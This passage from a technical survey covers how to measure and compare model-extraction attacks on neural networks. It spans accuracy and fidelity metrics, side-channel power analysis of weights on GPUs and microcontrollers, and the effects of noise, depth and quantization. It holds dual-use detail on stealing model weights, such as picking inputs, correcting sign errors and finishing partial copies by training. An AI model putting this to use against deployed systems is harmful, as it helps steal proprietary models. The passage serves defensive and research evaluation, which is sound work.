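The remaining search space is the number of designs that still fit the evidence. It is more useful than the size of the reduction, which depends on how researchers define the starting space (see section four). *Cache Telepathy* left 16 candidates for VGG-16, or log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty, so an attacker would have 16 networks to train.

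### Weights

Let wᵢ be a true weight, ŵᵢ its recovered value and m the number of weights. Bitwise accuracy is the share of weights recovered exactly as stored:

bitwise accuracy = (number of weights with ŵᵢ = wᵢ) / m

The share of weights recovered exactly is a suitable measure for 8-bit weights, because an attacker can test every possible value. It can be too strict for floating-point weights. For example, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 in place of 0.89, which this measure counts as a failure. The maximum error, max |ŵᵢ − wᵢ|, shows how small that mistake was, but it depends only on the weight with the largest error. It also ignores the size of the weight, although an error of 0.05 matters much less for a weight of 3 than for a weight of 0.01.

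The maximum error is more informative when researchers report it for each layer. When Coqueret and colleagues extracted MobileNetv1, locating the critical points more precisely reduced the error in the last hidden layer from 0.05 to about 0.000025, although the error still grew with depth.

Pearson's correlation, whose formula is in section three, can also compare the true weights with the recovered ones. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change it, so (3, −2, 1) and (4, −1, 2) have a perfect correlation of 1. But neurons with these weights can give different outputs. With a = 1 and b = 4, ReLU(3a − 2b + 1) is 0 and ReLU(4a − b + 2) is 2.

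### Ranking candidate weights

Correlation power analysis produces a list of candidates for each weight, sorted by score. Standaert, Malkin and Yung (2009), in *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks*, defined two measures for such lists when the secret is part of a cryptographic key. If s is the true value and g₁, g₂, … are the candidates from best to worst, the success rate of order o is

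SR(o) = Pr[s is among g₁, …, g_o]

Guessing entropy is the average position of the correct value in the ranked list. In the distant-antenna experiment from section three, the correct values of three weights ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. The first-order success rate was therefore 1/3, the fifth-order rate was 2/3 and the guessing entropy was (1 + 5 + 12)/3 = 6. A random ordering would have given a guessing entropy of about 2,554. The signal therefore carried information about the weights, even though the top candidate was wrong for two of the three, but three weights are too few for a reliable estimate of either measure.

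Both measures change with the number of traces, so papers have to state that number. Standaert and colleagues point out that a short list of candidates after a few traces can be more dangerous than the exact key after many, because the attacker can test the remaining candidates by other means.

Both measures apply directly to a single weight but are harder to extend to a whole network. A common encryption key has 16 bytes, while a network can have millions of weights. If an attack has a 99.9% chance of getting each weight right, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 weights all right and practically no chance with 100,000. In practice, a mistake in one weight also spoils the predictions for later weights, so a success rate measured with the earlier weights already known overstates a complete attack's success.

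Unlike a cryptographic key, a recovered weight may still be useful if it is slightly wrong. Guessing entropy doesn't distinguish between an attack that ranks 3.01 above the true value of 3 and one that ranks 6 above it, so papers should also report the size of the error.

Standaert and colleagues measure the device separately from the attacker, since an attack can fail either because the device leaks little or because the attacker analyses the leakage badly. Their measure of leakage is the mutual information

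I(S; L) = H(S) − H(S | L)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret before the measurement and H(S | L) is what remains afterwards. An unknown 8-bit value has 8 bits of uncertainty, for example. A noise-free reading of its Hamming weight removes about 2.5 of them on average, however skilled the attacker is.

### Wrong weights, identical behaviour

Suppose a network computes 4 × ReLU(3a − 2b + 1) + 2 × ReLU(a + b), and an attacker recovers 2 × ReLU(a + b) + 2 × ReLU(6a − 4b + 2).

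| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Copy | 1, 1, 0 | 6, −4, 2 | 2, 2 |

When the two networks are compared position by position, only one of the eight numbers matches, the maximum error is 5, and the correlation is 0.07. The networks still give the same output for every input, because the copy differs only in that its neurons are in reverse order and one neuron's output is doubled while the weight applied to it is halved.

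An evaluator has to align the networks before comparing their weights fairly. Carlini and colleagues (2020) matched each recovered neuron to an original one, rescaled it and adjusted the next layer to compensate. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) similarly searches for the equivalent network closest to the original before measuring the distance between them. It also covers tanh, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

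The freedom to rescale also reduces how much a query attacker has to find. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) calculates that a ReLU network with m 64-bit parameters and n neurons has 64 × (m − n) secret bits. The example has eight parameters and two hidden neurons, so the attacker needs 384 bits instead of 512.

Alignment can fail even when the copy is excellent. Carlini and colleagues found networks whose outputs differed by less than 10⁻¹³ on almost all inputs but whose weights they couldn't align. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that some ReLU networks have equivalent versions that reordering and rescaling can't produce. A poor weight score after a failed alignment is therefore weak evidence of a poor copy. This is mainly a problem for query attacks, since an attacker who measures the device usually recovers the weights in the order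 the chip uses them.

### How much weight error a network tolerates

A close match between recovered and original weights doesn't guarantee an accurate copy. Horváth and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the weights of CIFAR-10 image classifiers and tested the noisy models. To stay above 77.8% accuracy, MobileNet needed a correlation of more than 0.9994 between its original and noisy weights. To stay above 80%, MobileNet needed 0.9995, while DenseNet-121 needed only 0.997.

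These correlations look almost the same, but the amounts of noise behind them are quite different. If the noise is independent of the weights and r is its standard deviation divided by theirs, then

ρ = 1/√(1 + r²)

A correlation of 0.9995 corresponds to about 3.2% noise and a correlation of 0.997 to about 7.8%, so DenseNet-121 tolerated roughly two and a half times as much noise.

Horváth and colleagues expected deeper networks to be more sensitive to errors, because errors in one layer distort the inputs to the next. They estimate that each value in MobileNet's second layer combines 27 noisy terms, which multiplies the error variance by 27. Among ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, the deeper ones were more sensitive. But DenseNet-121 has 121 layers and MobileNet has 27, so depth alone can't explain why their sensitivity differs.

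They conclude that existing attacks can't recover MobileNet accurately enough, because the best extraction accuracy they found was 99.75% and MobileNet needs 99.94%. This comparison treats a correlation as if it were a percentage of correct weights. The simulation also spread small errors over all the weights, whereas a real attack may recover most of them exactly and get a few badly wrong. (In 2026, Qaiss and colleagues found that approximate copies can work well, as the next section explains.)

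### Two models with 80% accuracy

Let f be the original model, f̂ the copy and yᵢ the correct label for test input xᵢ. With N inputs, and with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise,

task accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with the original model's accuracy. An 80% accurate copy is a success if the original also scores 80%, but a poor result if the original scores 99%.

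Here are two models that label ten photographs as cat (C) or dog (D):

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Original | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |
| Copy | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D |

Each model gets eight right, but they agree only on the first six, so fidelity is 60%. That is the lowest possible figure for these accuracies, because two models with two mistakes each can disagree on at most four photographs. If their mistakes were independent, the expected agreement would be

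c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement c_obs for this chance level:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from independent mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when models are accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers, each 95% accurate, who agree 90.5% of the time by chance. A fidelity of 91% between two such models would be almost no evidence of copying.

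This version of kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement, which is correct only when there are two classes. With more classes, the models can give different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) therefore gives a lower bound that counts only shared correct answers. For two independent models with 90% accuracy, this bound is 81%.

### Near-identical outputs

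Labels hide small differences in a model's scores. Carlini and colleagues define two models as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for a random input x from S,

Pr[|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the outputs differ by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of the inputs. For the digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons from section six, they report an ε of about 10⁻⁸ at a δ of 10⁻⁹. They estimated ε by running both models on a billion random inputs and taking the largest difference in output. A billion tests can't quite establish a δ that small, since a true failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would go undetected about 5% of the time. They also compared the aligned weights to calculate an upper bound on ε for all inputs (δ = 0) of about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

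When ε is small, the copy's labels usually also match the original's. If every score is within ε of the original's and the top class leads by more than 2ε, the copy must choose the same class.

Some papers measure transferability, the share of altered inputs fooling the copy that also fool the original. This measure suits attackers who want the copy for a second attack. The figures are hard to compare because larger alterations generally transfer more easily, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that the maximum alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across 12 papers that reported transferability.

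### Fidelity depends on the test inputs

Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes for a clothing classifier and measured how often they agreed with the original on three sets of inputs. Some substitutes used the same starting weights and order of training data as the original, while others used different ones.

| Test inputs | Same start and order | Different start and order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 93.7% | 93.4% |
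| Photographs altered to fool the original | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

The same kind of copy can thus score 93% or 60%, depending on the test images. Ordinary photographs suit an attacker who wants a working classifier, and altered ones suit an attacker who plans to fool the original. The models had an accuracy of about 90%, so two models with independent errors would agree at least about 81% of the time, which is only about 12 points below the 93.4%.

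High fidelity can also be too easy to reach on random noise. If the original labels 95% of noise images "bag", a program that always answers "bag" has a fidelity of 95%. The 98.5% agreement on noise in the 2026 label-only attack by Ito and colleagues is therefore impressive only if no single label dominates. The agreement expected by chance is Σ pₖqₖ, where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of inputs that the original and the copy assign to class k.

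### What the attacker could do without the attack

A substitute can also agree with the original because both learned from similar data. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion private photographs. Their substitute, trained on the classifier's outputs for 1.3 million public images, reached a fidelity of 94.64% on a looser measure based on each model's five most likely classes. A network of the same design, trained on the public labels for those images without querying the classifier, reached 93.93%, so the queries added less than one percentage point.

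Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, found that success depended more on access to data like the original's training data than on how the attacker chose the queries. Publicly pretrained networks can provide a similar head start. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, pretrained a substitute on unlabelled images, then used 1,800 queries to copy a commercial filter for explicit pictures with 95.1% fidelity. Measuring how much the queries contributed would also require the score of the same pretrained substitute after training on labels from another source. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, 29 did not mention whether the substitute was pretrained.

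The same principle applies to side channels. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, study attackers who exploit the explanations that some services attach to their answers. They argue that the correct baseline is the same attacker without the extra signal:

gain = score with the signal − score without it

A comparison measures the side-channel signal's contribution only if everything else stays the same, including the number of queries, the attacker's prior knowledge, the substitute model, the data and the search method.

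### Inputs and base rates

Precision and recall, which section one introduced, also suit attacks that recognize private inputs. Precision P depends on recall R, on the false-alarm rate F and on the base rate π, the share of all inputs that are targets:

P = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

The digit-recognition attack by Horváth and colleagues, from section two, was right for 886 of 1,000 test images. Always guessing "1", the most common digit, would have been right for 127. The attack found 101 of the 122 threes, a recall of 82.8%. It also labelled 15 of the other 878 digits as threes, a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Of the 116 images it labelled as threes, 101 were correct, a precision of 87%.

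With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall to about 33% if only one input in 100 were a three. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday include recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate among the suitable measures for privacy attacks. A reader can use the recall and false-alarm rate to calculate precision for any base rate.

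## How test models and noise change the result

An attack's score also depends on the network being attacked. Most published attacks on weights stop after the first layer or two, often in a network with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues tested the case where the attacker had to recover every layer of a trained network, and found that correlation power analysis (CPA) runs into problems that better measuring equipment would not solve.

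### An attack without noise

Qaiss and colleagues simulated the measurements by running the network on each input and calculating the Hamming weight of every partial sum, or its Hamming distance from the previous sum. The attacker knew the architecture and saw these values exactly. No real attacker has traces this clean, but because they contain no noise, any failure comes from the network itself or from the method.

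The attack recovered the weights one after another, as in section three, so a wrong weight could mislead the attacker about later ones. (The attacker did not have to recover the parameters of the batch normalization steps.)

The main target was a CIFAR-10 image classifier with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight exactly, whereas a noise-free CPA attack on AES, a standard cipher, recovers the full key from fewer than ten. Errors soon reached zero in the first and last layers but fell slowly in the second and fourth convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer.

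AES is easier to attack because it scrambles each key byte together with known data. A guess that is wrong by even one bit predicts a very different signal and soon stops matching the traces. A neural network only multiplies and adds before each activation function, so a slightly wrong weight predicts almost the same signal as the right one.

### Neighbouring weights with the same sum

Rounding can make two neighbouring weights impossible to tell apart. FP16 can store only certain numbers, and the gaps between them grow with the size of the number. The gap is 1/2,048 (about 0.0005) between 0.5 and 1, and 1/128 (about 0.008) between 8 and 16.

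Suppose the partial sum is 8, the next input is 1 and the true weight is 0.5, so the new sum is 8.5. The next larger weight that FP16 can store is about 0.5005, which would give 8.5005, but the processor rounds this to 8.5. 25 different weights between about 0.496 and 0.504 all give 8.5, so even a perfect measurement of this run can't tell them apart. If the partial sum had been 0, the results would have been 0.5 and 0.5005, which have different bits.

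The attacker therefore benefits from runs where the earlier sum is small. Such runs become rarer towards the end of a long filter, because partial sums tend to grow as the network adds more terms. Qaiss and colleagues found that rounding in the multiplication alone gave neighbouring weights the same product for about 25% of inputs. After the addition, neighbouring weights gave the same sum for about 50% of inputs at the second weight in a filter, and for nearly all inputs at the last weights of the longest filters.

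Two different sums can have the same Hamming weight (the number of 1 bits). They are less likely to have the same Hamming distance, which also depends on the previous sum, so the choice of leakage model affects how many traces the attack needs. A copy of the classifier reached the original's accuracy with 5,000 traces under the Hamming-distance model and 20,000 under the Hamming-weight model.

### Signs and powers of two

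A floating-point number and its negative differ only in the sign bit. After a ReLU, the inputs to the next layer are never negative. If the attacker flips the sign of every weight in a filter, every partial sum changes only in its sign bit. The Hamming distance between consecutive sums stays the same because both sign bits flip. With the Hamming-weight model, flipping the sign of the first weight changes every nonzero prediction by one bit in the same direction, and correlation ignores a constant difference. In theory, inputs of zero distinguish a weight from its negative, but the predictions for the two still had a correlation above 0.998 after Qaiss and colleagues added thousands of zeros.

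In the main experiment, this error made copies from 6,000 or 7,000 traces less accurate than the copy from only 5,000, because the attack had inverted the signs of weights in the last layer. The attacker can correct this with a few labelled images. If the copy consistently gets one class wrong, the attacker flips the signs of that class's weights.

Doubling a weight causes a similar problem. It changes only the exponent bits of the product, so the number of 1 bits often changes by at most one. At the first weight of a filter, where there is no earlier sum, the most similar rival with a different exponent stayed within this one-bit difference in at least 98% of cases. The noise-free attack can still use these small differences, but noise can easily hide them.

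Fillo and colleagues ran into both problems when they measured a real microcontroller with a true weight of 1.43. After the first stage of their search, the six leading candidates were 1.43, −1.43, and 1.43 divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16. In one sequence of traces, the true weight needed only seven traces to rank above its 1,024 nearest neighbours, but the attack needed 446 to reject 1.43 divided by 256. The experiment is good evidence that exponents are hard to identify on real hardware, but it avoids most of the rounding problem because the target was the first weight of its neuron, so no earlier sum could mask small differences.

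### Inaccurate weights, accurate copy

The copy made with 5,000 traces matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, even though many of the copy's weights were wrong. After correcting the signs, Qaiss and colleagues used the copy to prepare a second attack, altering images to fool it. These images fooled the original about as often as images prepared with the original itself.

Many small errors disappear inside the network. If a neuron's correct total is −0.3 and the copy calculates −0.2, ReLU turns both into 0. Rounding can also remove a difference when the network adds a small number to a large one. Qaiss and colleagues found that ReLU and batch normalization made errors less common, while convolutions and max pooling, which combine several values, made them more common.

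They also tested error propagation within a filter by changing one weight to the next number that FP16 can store. After a few more additions, over 80% of the partial sums were again identical to the correct ones. Rounding thus hides the exact weight from the attacker but also limits the damage from a slightly wrong guess. Small errors in earlier weights therefore rarely cause later errors, so an attacker gains little by going back to correct them.

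This result is compatible with the 2024 simulation by Horváth and colleagues in section eight, where slight errors in the weights could ruin a copy, because the errors in the two simulations were of very different sizes. Confusing a weight with its nearest neighbour in FP16 changes it by at most about 0.1%. If every weight had such an error, the formula in section eight would give a correlation above 0.999999 between the true and recovered weights. MobileNet needed a correlation of only about 0.9995, which corresponds to errors of around 3%. The 2024 result is a better guide to attacks in which noise causes large errors.

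### Deeper networks

Qaiss and colleagues repeated the noise-free attack on two larger CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Network | Layers to extract | Weights | Original accuracy | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Within VGG-11, an approximate copy of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

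Deep layers are harder to extract partly because their inputs vary less. A classifier maps many different photographs of dogs to one label, so it discards differences between them along the way. CPA relies on those differences to reject wrong candidates. If an input is always zero, CPA can't recover the weight it is multiplied by, although that weight doesn't affect the copy's outputs either.

A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the image, so the attacker can choose which position to use. Earlier attacks typically used one fixed position, but Qaiss and colleagues chose, for each weight, the position where the inputs took the most distinct values. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed at a fixed position but succeeded with this choice. Fully connected layers don't offer a choice because each weight has only one input.

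On ResNet-18, the attack with 200,000 traces failed in the second-to-last layer, even with adaptive positions. The run took about 2,400 GPU hours and would cost more than $5,000 on rented hardware. Qaiss and colleagues say the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of layers. Their results fit this, but they compared only three classifiers of small images, and 200,000 traces is only a lower bound for ResNet-18. They think their methods are unlikely to scale to large language models, which can have around 100 layers.

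### Random weights and random inputs

Cryptographers can test an attack on random keys because real keys are random, but Qaiss and colleagues found that random weights are a poor substitute for trained ones. They gave the main classifier's architecture random weights in two ways. With weights drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, as in *BarraCUDA*, the values in the network grew until they exceeded the FP16 range. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases, the inputs to the deeper layers varied little. With 10,000 traces, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards, while on the trained network it recovered weights from much deeper layers.

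Inputs made of random pixels also caused more errors than photographs in nearly every layer, and the gap was much larger in the deeper ones. Among realistic images, those that the model usually misclassified revealed less about the deeper layers. An attacker who can choose the inputs would therefore do better with realistic images that the model usually classifies correctly.

By contrast, *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* found almost identical results for random and trained weights. That study attacked a single layer and fed it random inputs, so earlier layers couldn't reduce the variety of those inputs. Random weights can therefore be adequate for testing whether one layer leaks, but they are unreliable for estimating how hard it is to extract a whole network.

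### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces of the main classifier. They measured the noise's standard deviation σ in units of a single bit's effect on the signal. With σ = 4, they needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy, instead of 5,000. With σ = 8 they needed about 400,000, and with σ = 16, 800,000 were not enough.

The noise on a real GPU appears to be much greater. Qaiss and colleagues could not read the noise level directly from the *BarraCUDA* data, so they simulated that experiment with 12.24 million traces and chose σ = 850, which gave similar results.

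A rough calculation shows how weak the signal is at this level. If each of 16 bits flips half the time, independently of the others, the Hamming distance has a standard deviation of 2. The correct weight's predictions then have a correlation with the measurements of

ρ = 2/√(2² + 850²) ≈ 0.0024

With 12.24 million traces, an unrelated prediction typically has a correlation of about 1/√12,240,000, or 0.0003, by chance. The correct weight has a correlation of about 0.0024, so it stands out from unrelated candidates. But a neighbouring weight predicts nearly the same signal, so its correlation is also close to 0.0024, and noise can easily make it higher than the correct weight's.

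The calibration run attacked EfficientNet, an image classifier, and copied several choices that favour the attacker. Qaiss and colleagues repeated this attack under more realistic conditions, with the same noise level and number of traces.

| | Favourable test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Network's weights | Random | Trained |
| Inputs | Random | Images of the kind the network handles |
| Earlier weights used in predictions | True values | Recovered values, errors included |
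| Correct weights in the first layer | 85.76% of 864 | 33.9% of 864 |
| Correct weights in the second layer | 76.39% of 288 | 1.74% of 288 |

Changing the test reduced the first-layer score by more than half. The researchers made all three changes together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Errors from the first layer also distort the inputs that the attacker uses for predictions in the second, which helps explain why the attack almost completely failed there. The main classifier gave a similar first-layer score of 38.3%, so the poor result is not specific to EfficientNet.

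The value of 850 depends on the leakage model as well as the hardware. *BarraCUDA* treated the activity of other GPU threads as noise, whereas Horvath and colleagues used some of it as signal in *Kraken* (see section three). The calibrated result is strong evidence against the earlier method, but a better leakage model could reduce the effective noise with the same equipment.

Horvath and colleagues still consider extracting all the layers a challenge, largely because of the computation each weight requires. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that cleaner measurements and more traces will be enough, and expect practical full extraction to need new techniques.

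### Finishing a partial copy by training

An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can still use them. The attacker can tell where recovery fails because the best candidate for each weight no longer scores clearly higher than the others. They can then keep the layers before that point, randomly initialise the rest and train the network on labelled images.

Qaiss and colleagues tried this on all three classifiers, using up to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured how many images the attacker needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The more layers the attack had recovered, the fewer images the training took and the more useful the copy was for making images that fool the original.

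This makes partial recovery valuable to someone who has traces but little labelled data. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because these experiments used layers from noise-free attacks and images from the original model's training dataset. At the calibrated noise level, the attack recovered even the first layer poorly.

### Integer models

Many devices run quantized networks, which store their weights as small integers instead of floating-point numbers. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that these networks may be easier to attack, but did not test any. It is reasonable to expect this because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and integer addition doesn't round as long as the total fits. In the rounding example, weights of 3 and 4 would give sums of 11 and 12, which the attacker could tell apart.

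Mohammadi and colleagues consider side-channel attacks especially effective on quantized and binary networks, because an attacker has fewer candidate values to test for each weight. For binary networks, whose weights have only two possible values, Horváth and colleagues report recovery rates of 99.99% to 100% in earlier work.

In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), Jap, Breier and colleagues simulated an attack on an 8-bit version of GoogLeNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. The simulation allowed each bit of a value to contribute a different amount to the signal. They used 100,000 traces per attack and estimated the recovery rates from 250 attacks on random weights and 250 on random biases. The original model's accuracy was 62.36%.

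| How the bits leak | What the attacker assumes | Weights correct | Biases correct | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost equally | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
| Very unequally | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Very unequally | The true contribution of each bit | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

The last copy worked well with fewer than half of its weights exactly right, so integer networks can also tolerate many errors. The copy with 0.10% accuracy did no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes, probably because of its biases, which were off by about 26,000 on average, compared with only about 1 for its weights. Jap and colleagues expect such a bad mismatch between the leakage and the attacker's assumption to be rare in practice.

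The simulation was much easier to attack than the one by Qaiss and colleagues because it used random inputs for each weight and targeted a single product instead of a running sum. This avoided the loss of variety in deep layers and the effect of earlier mistakes. The noise was also low, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. *Influence of Parallelism* shows how much results for 8-bit weights can differ between simulation and real measurements. For a single multiplying unit in simulation, the correct candidate had a correlation of 1 and the best wrong one had about 0.2. On the real FPGA in section three, the two correlations were almost equal.

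*Kraken* recovered all 288 first-layer weights, which is the best measured evidence on a GPU. The evidence therefore supports the view that integer weights are easier to recover one layer at a time. It is weaker for whole networks, because using integers doesn't restore the variety that deeper layers lose.

### From one chip to another

Jap and colleagues' third attacker knew exactly how much each bit contributed to the signal. A real attacker would have to learn this from another device, and two chips of the same model can differ. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026) says researchers have often overlooked this problem. One team it describes had to adapt its profile to the new device with additional training. Another succeeded on an 8-bit chip by processing the traces to reduce the differences and choosing its training devices carefully. With electromagnetic measurements,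 the attacker may also place the probe in a slightly different position on the new device.

For neural networks, the clearest test of transfer in the earlier sections is of an attack that recovers the architecture. Maia and colleagues' classifier worked well on a second graphics card of the same model but much less well on some other cards. Attacks that recover weights rely on much smaller differences in the signal, so they may transfer less well. Fillo and colleagues used one board for both profiling and attack, and they leave tests on other devices and in other measurement sessions to future work. Their low number of traces is therefore a best case for an attacker who has to profile a different chip.

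The attack by Coqueret and colleagues in section seven avoids the transfer problem because it needs no profiling device. It also doesn't need correlation to choose between neighbouring weights, so the limits that Qaiss and colleagues found for CPA don't apply to it directly. But a full extraction with realistic noise could change that result too.

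## Comparing attacks that assume different attackers

The two attacks in section seven were hard to compare even with the same network design. Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by planning the comparison before running the attacks.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Write down every field of each attack's threat model, including help that exists only in the laboratory, such as a trigger signal or the true values of earlier weights.
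2. Fix the secret and the measure of success, for example the first-layer weights and bitwise accuracy, or a working copy and its fidelity on ordinary photographs.
3. Attack the same trained model in the same implementation.
4. Measure success at several levels of cost and plot one against the other.
5. Take away one of the attacker's advantages and repeat the attack. Then restore it and take away the next.

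Attacks can be hard to compare when they are tested on different targets. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, ran one basic query attack against several companies' facial-expression services, using the same photographs. The copy of Microsoft's service agreed with the original 84.0% of the time, but the copy of Amazon's agreed only 63.5% of the time. One reason was that Amazon sorted faces into eight classes instead of the usual seven. If two papers had each tested only one of these services, readers could have mistaken the 20-point gap for a difference between methods.

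The curve in step four matters because a single result depends on where the researchers stopped. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed, from the number the attack needed. An attack with a budget of a million queries may have stopped improving after 100,000.

Step five shows which advantage matters. In the realistic test described in section nine, Qaiss and colleagues changed three conditions at once, so we can't tell which one ruined the attack. Removing three advantages one at a time takes four experiments, including the original. This can still miss an advantage that matters if another can substitute for it. For example, an attacker might succeed without a profiling device or without chosen inputs, but fail when both are missing. Testing every combination of three advantages takes eight experiments.

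### Seven costs

- The count of victim traces includes repeated recordings of the same input.
- The count of queries includes any that the attacker uses to check the copy.
- Profiling effort covers the similar devices the attacker buys, the traces recorded on them and the time spent building a profile.
- Measurement time is how long the attacker needs to be near the device, on the same machine or connected to the service.
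- Computation is the processing needed to turn the recordings and answers into a result.
- Equipment is what the attacker has to buy or rent.
- Expertise is the skill and working time needed to develop the attack, and then to repeat it.

Some of this work is done once, while the rest must be repeated for each victim. The attack by Fillo and colleagues needed few traces from the victim but a great many for profiling. An attacker with one target has to collect both sets of traces for that target alone, but one who attacks a thousand similar devices can reuse the same profile on all of them, if it transfers.

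Failed attempts also use traces. If each attempt takes 100,000 traces and 30% succeed, the attacker needs about 333,000 traces per success on average. A paper that counts only the traces from the successful run would understate this number by a factor of more than three.

### Why traces and queries have no fixed exchange rate

Queries differ in how much information they return. A label from a ten-class model carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Some services also return a gradient, which gives how fast the output changes with each input value. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which a copy of the model reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

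The value of a trace varies even more. One trace can reveal most of a network's architecture, while a million traces from a noisy GPU may not reveal a single weight. The value also depends on what access the attacker already has. Knowing a neuron's state is much more useful to an attacker who can use it to choose the next input than to one who can only observe.

Prices depend on the attacker's situation, so they don't provide a common scale for comparing attacks. A customer pays for each query and risks attracting attention. Someone who has stolen a camera can run it all night for the price of the electricity, but had to get the camera first. We can convert every cost into euros for one of these attackers, but the result would not apply to the other.

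### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Five attacks target the same image classifier on the same chip, and each produces a copy with 95% fidelity on ordinary photographs. In all five, the attacker knows the architecture and chooses the inputs.

| Attack | Probe | Profiling device | Answers | Victim traces | Queries | Profiling traces | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
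| A | No | No | Soft labels | 0 | 2 million | 0 | 40 |
| B | No | No | Hard labels | 0 | 30 million | 0 | 200 |
| C | Yes | No | Hard labels | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 100 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Hard labels | 60,000 | 60,000 | 500,000 | 100 |
| E | Yes | Yes | Hard labels | 90,000 | 90,000 | 500,000 | 150 |

D and E have the same threat model, so their resource requirements are directly comparable. D is better at 95% fidelity, since it requires less than E or the same amount in every column. The order could change at another fidelity level. If E reached 80% fidelity with 10,000 traces and D needed 20,000, an attacker who wanted only a rough copy would choose E.

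Comparisons this direct are rare. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers into 24 groups according to what the attacker knows. A quarter of the groups were empty, and the largest had at most 11 papers. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend using earlier attacks from the same group as baselines.

When one threat model is strictly weaker than another, comparing attacks under the two shows how much the extra capability helps. Replacing hard labels with soft ones (B to A) cuts the queries by a factor of 15. Adding a probe (B to C) cuts them by a factor of 33, but the attacker must record 900,000 traces. Adding a profiling device (C to D) cuts the victim traces by a factor of 15, but the total including profiling traces falls only from 900,000 to 560,000.

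These figures describe the best known attack for each threat model, so a new method could change any of them. They also apply only to this target. For example, in one of the cleaner experiments that Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday describe, adding explanations to a service's answers raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10 photographs.

A and C assume attackers that are incomparable in the sense of section two, because A's attacker sees soft labels and C's has a probe. Neither attack is better overall, but researchers can remove the attacks that nobody would have a reason to choose. One attack dominates another if it assumes no more, uses no more of any resource in the table, succeeds at least as well, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. D dominates E, but no attack dominates A, B, C or D. B uses a lot of resources,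 but it works for an attacker who has neither a probe nor soft labels.

The undominated set is unranked, but an owner can narrow it down. If the product never shows scores, A is impossible. If it also stops working after a million inputs, so is B. That leaves C and D, which differ mainly in the time they take. At 100 traces a second, C needs two and a half hours with the victim's device. D needs about 83 minutes of profiling elsewhere, then ten minutes with the victim's device. A hospital employee on a short break could carry out D but not C, while a thief who keeps the device has time for either.

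### Detecting a leak is easier than extracting a model

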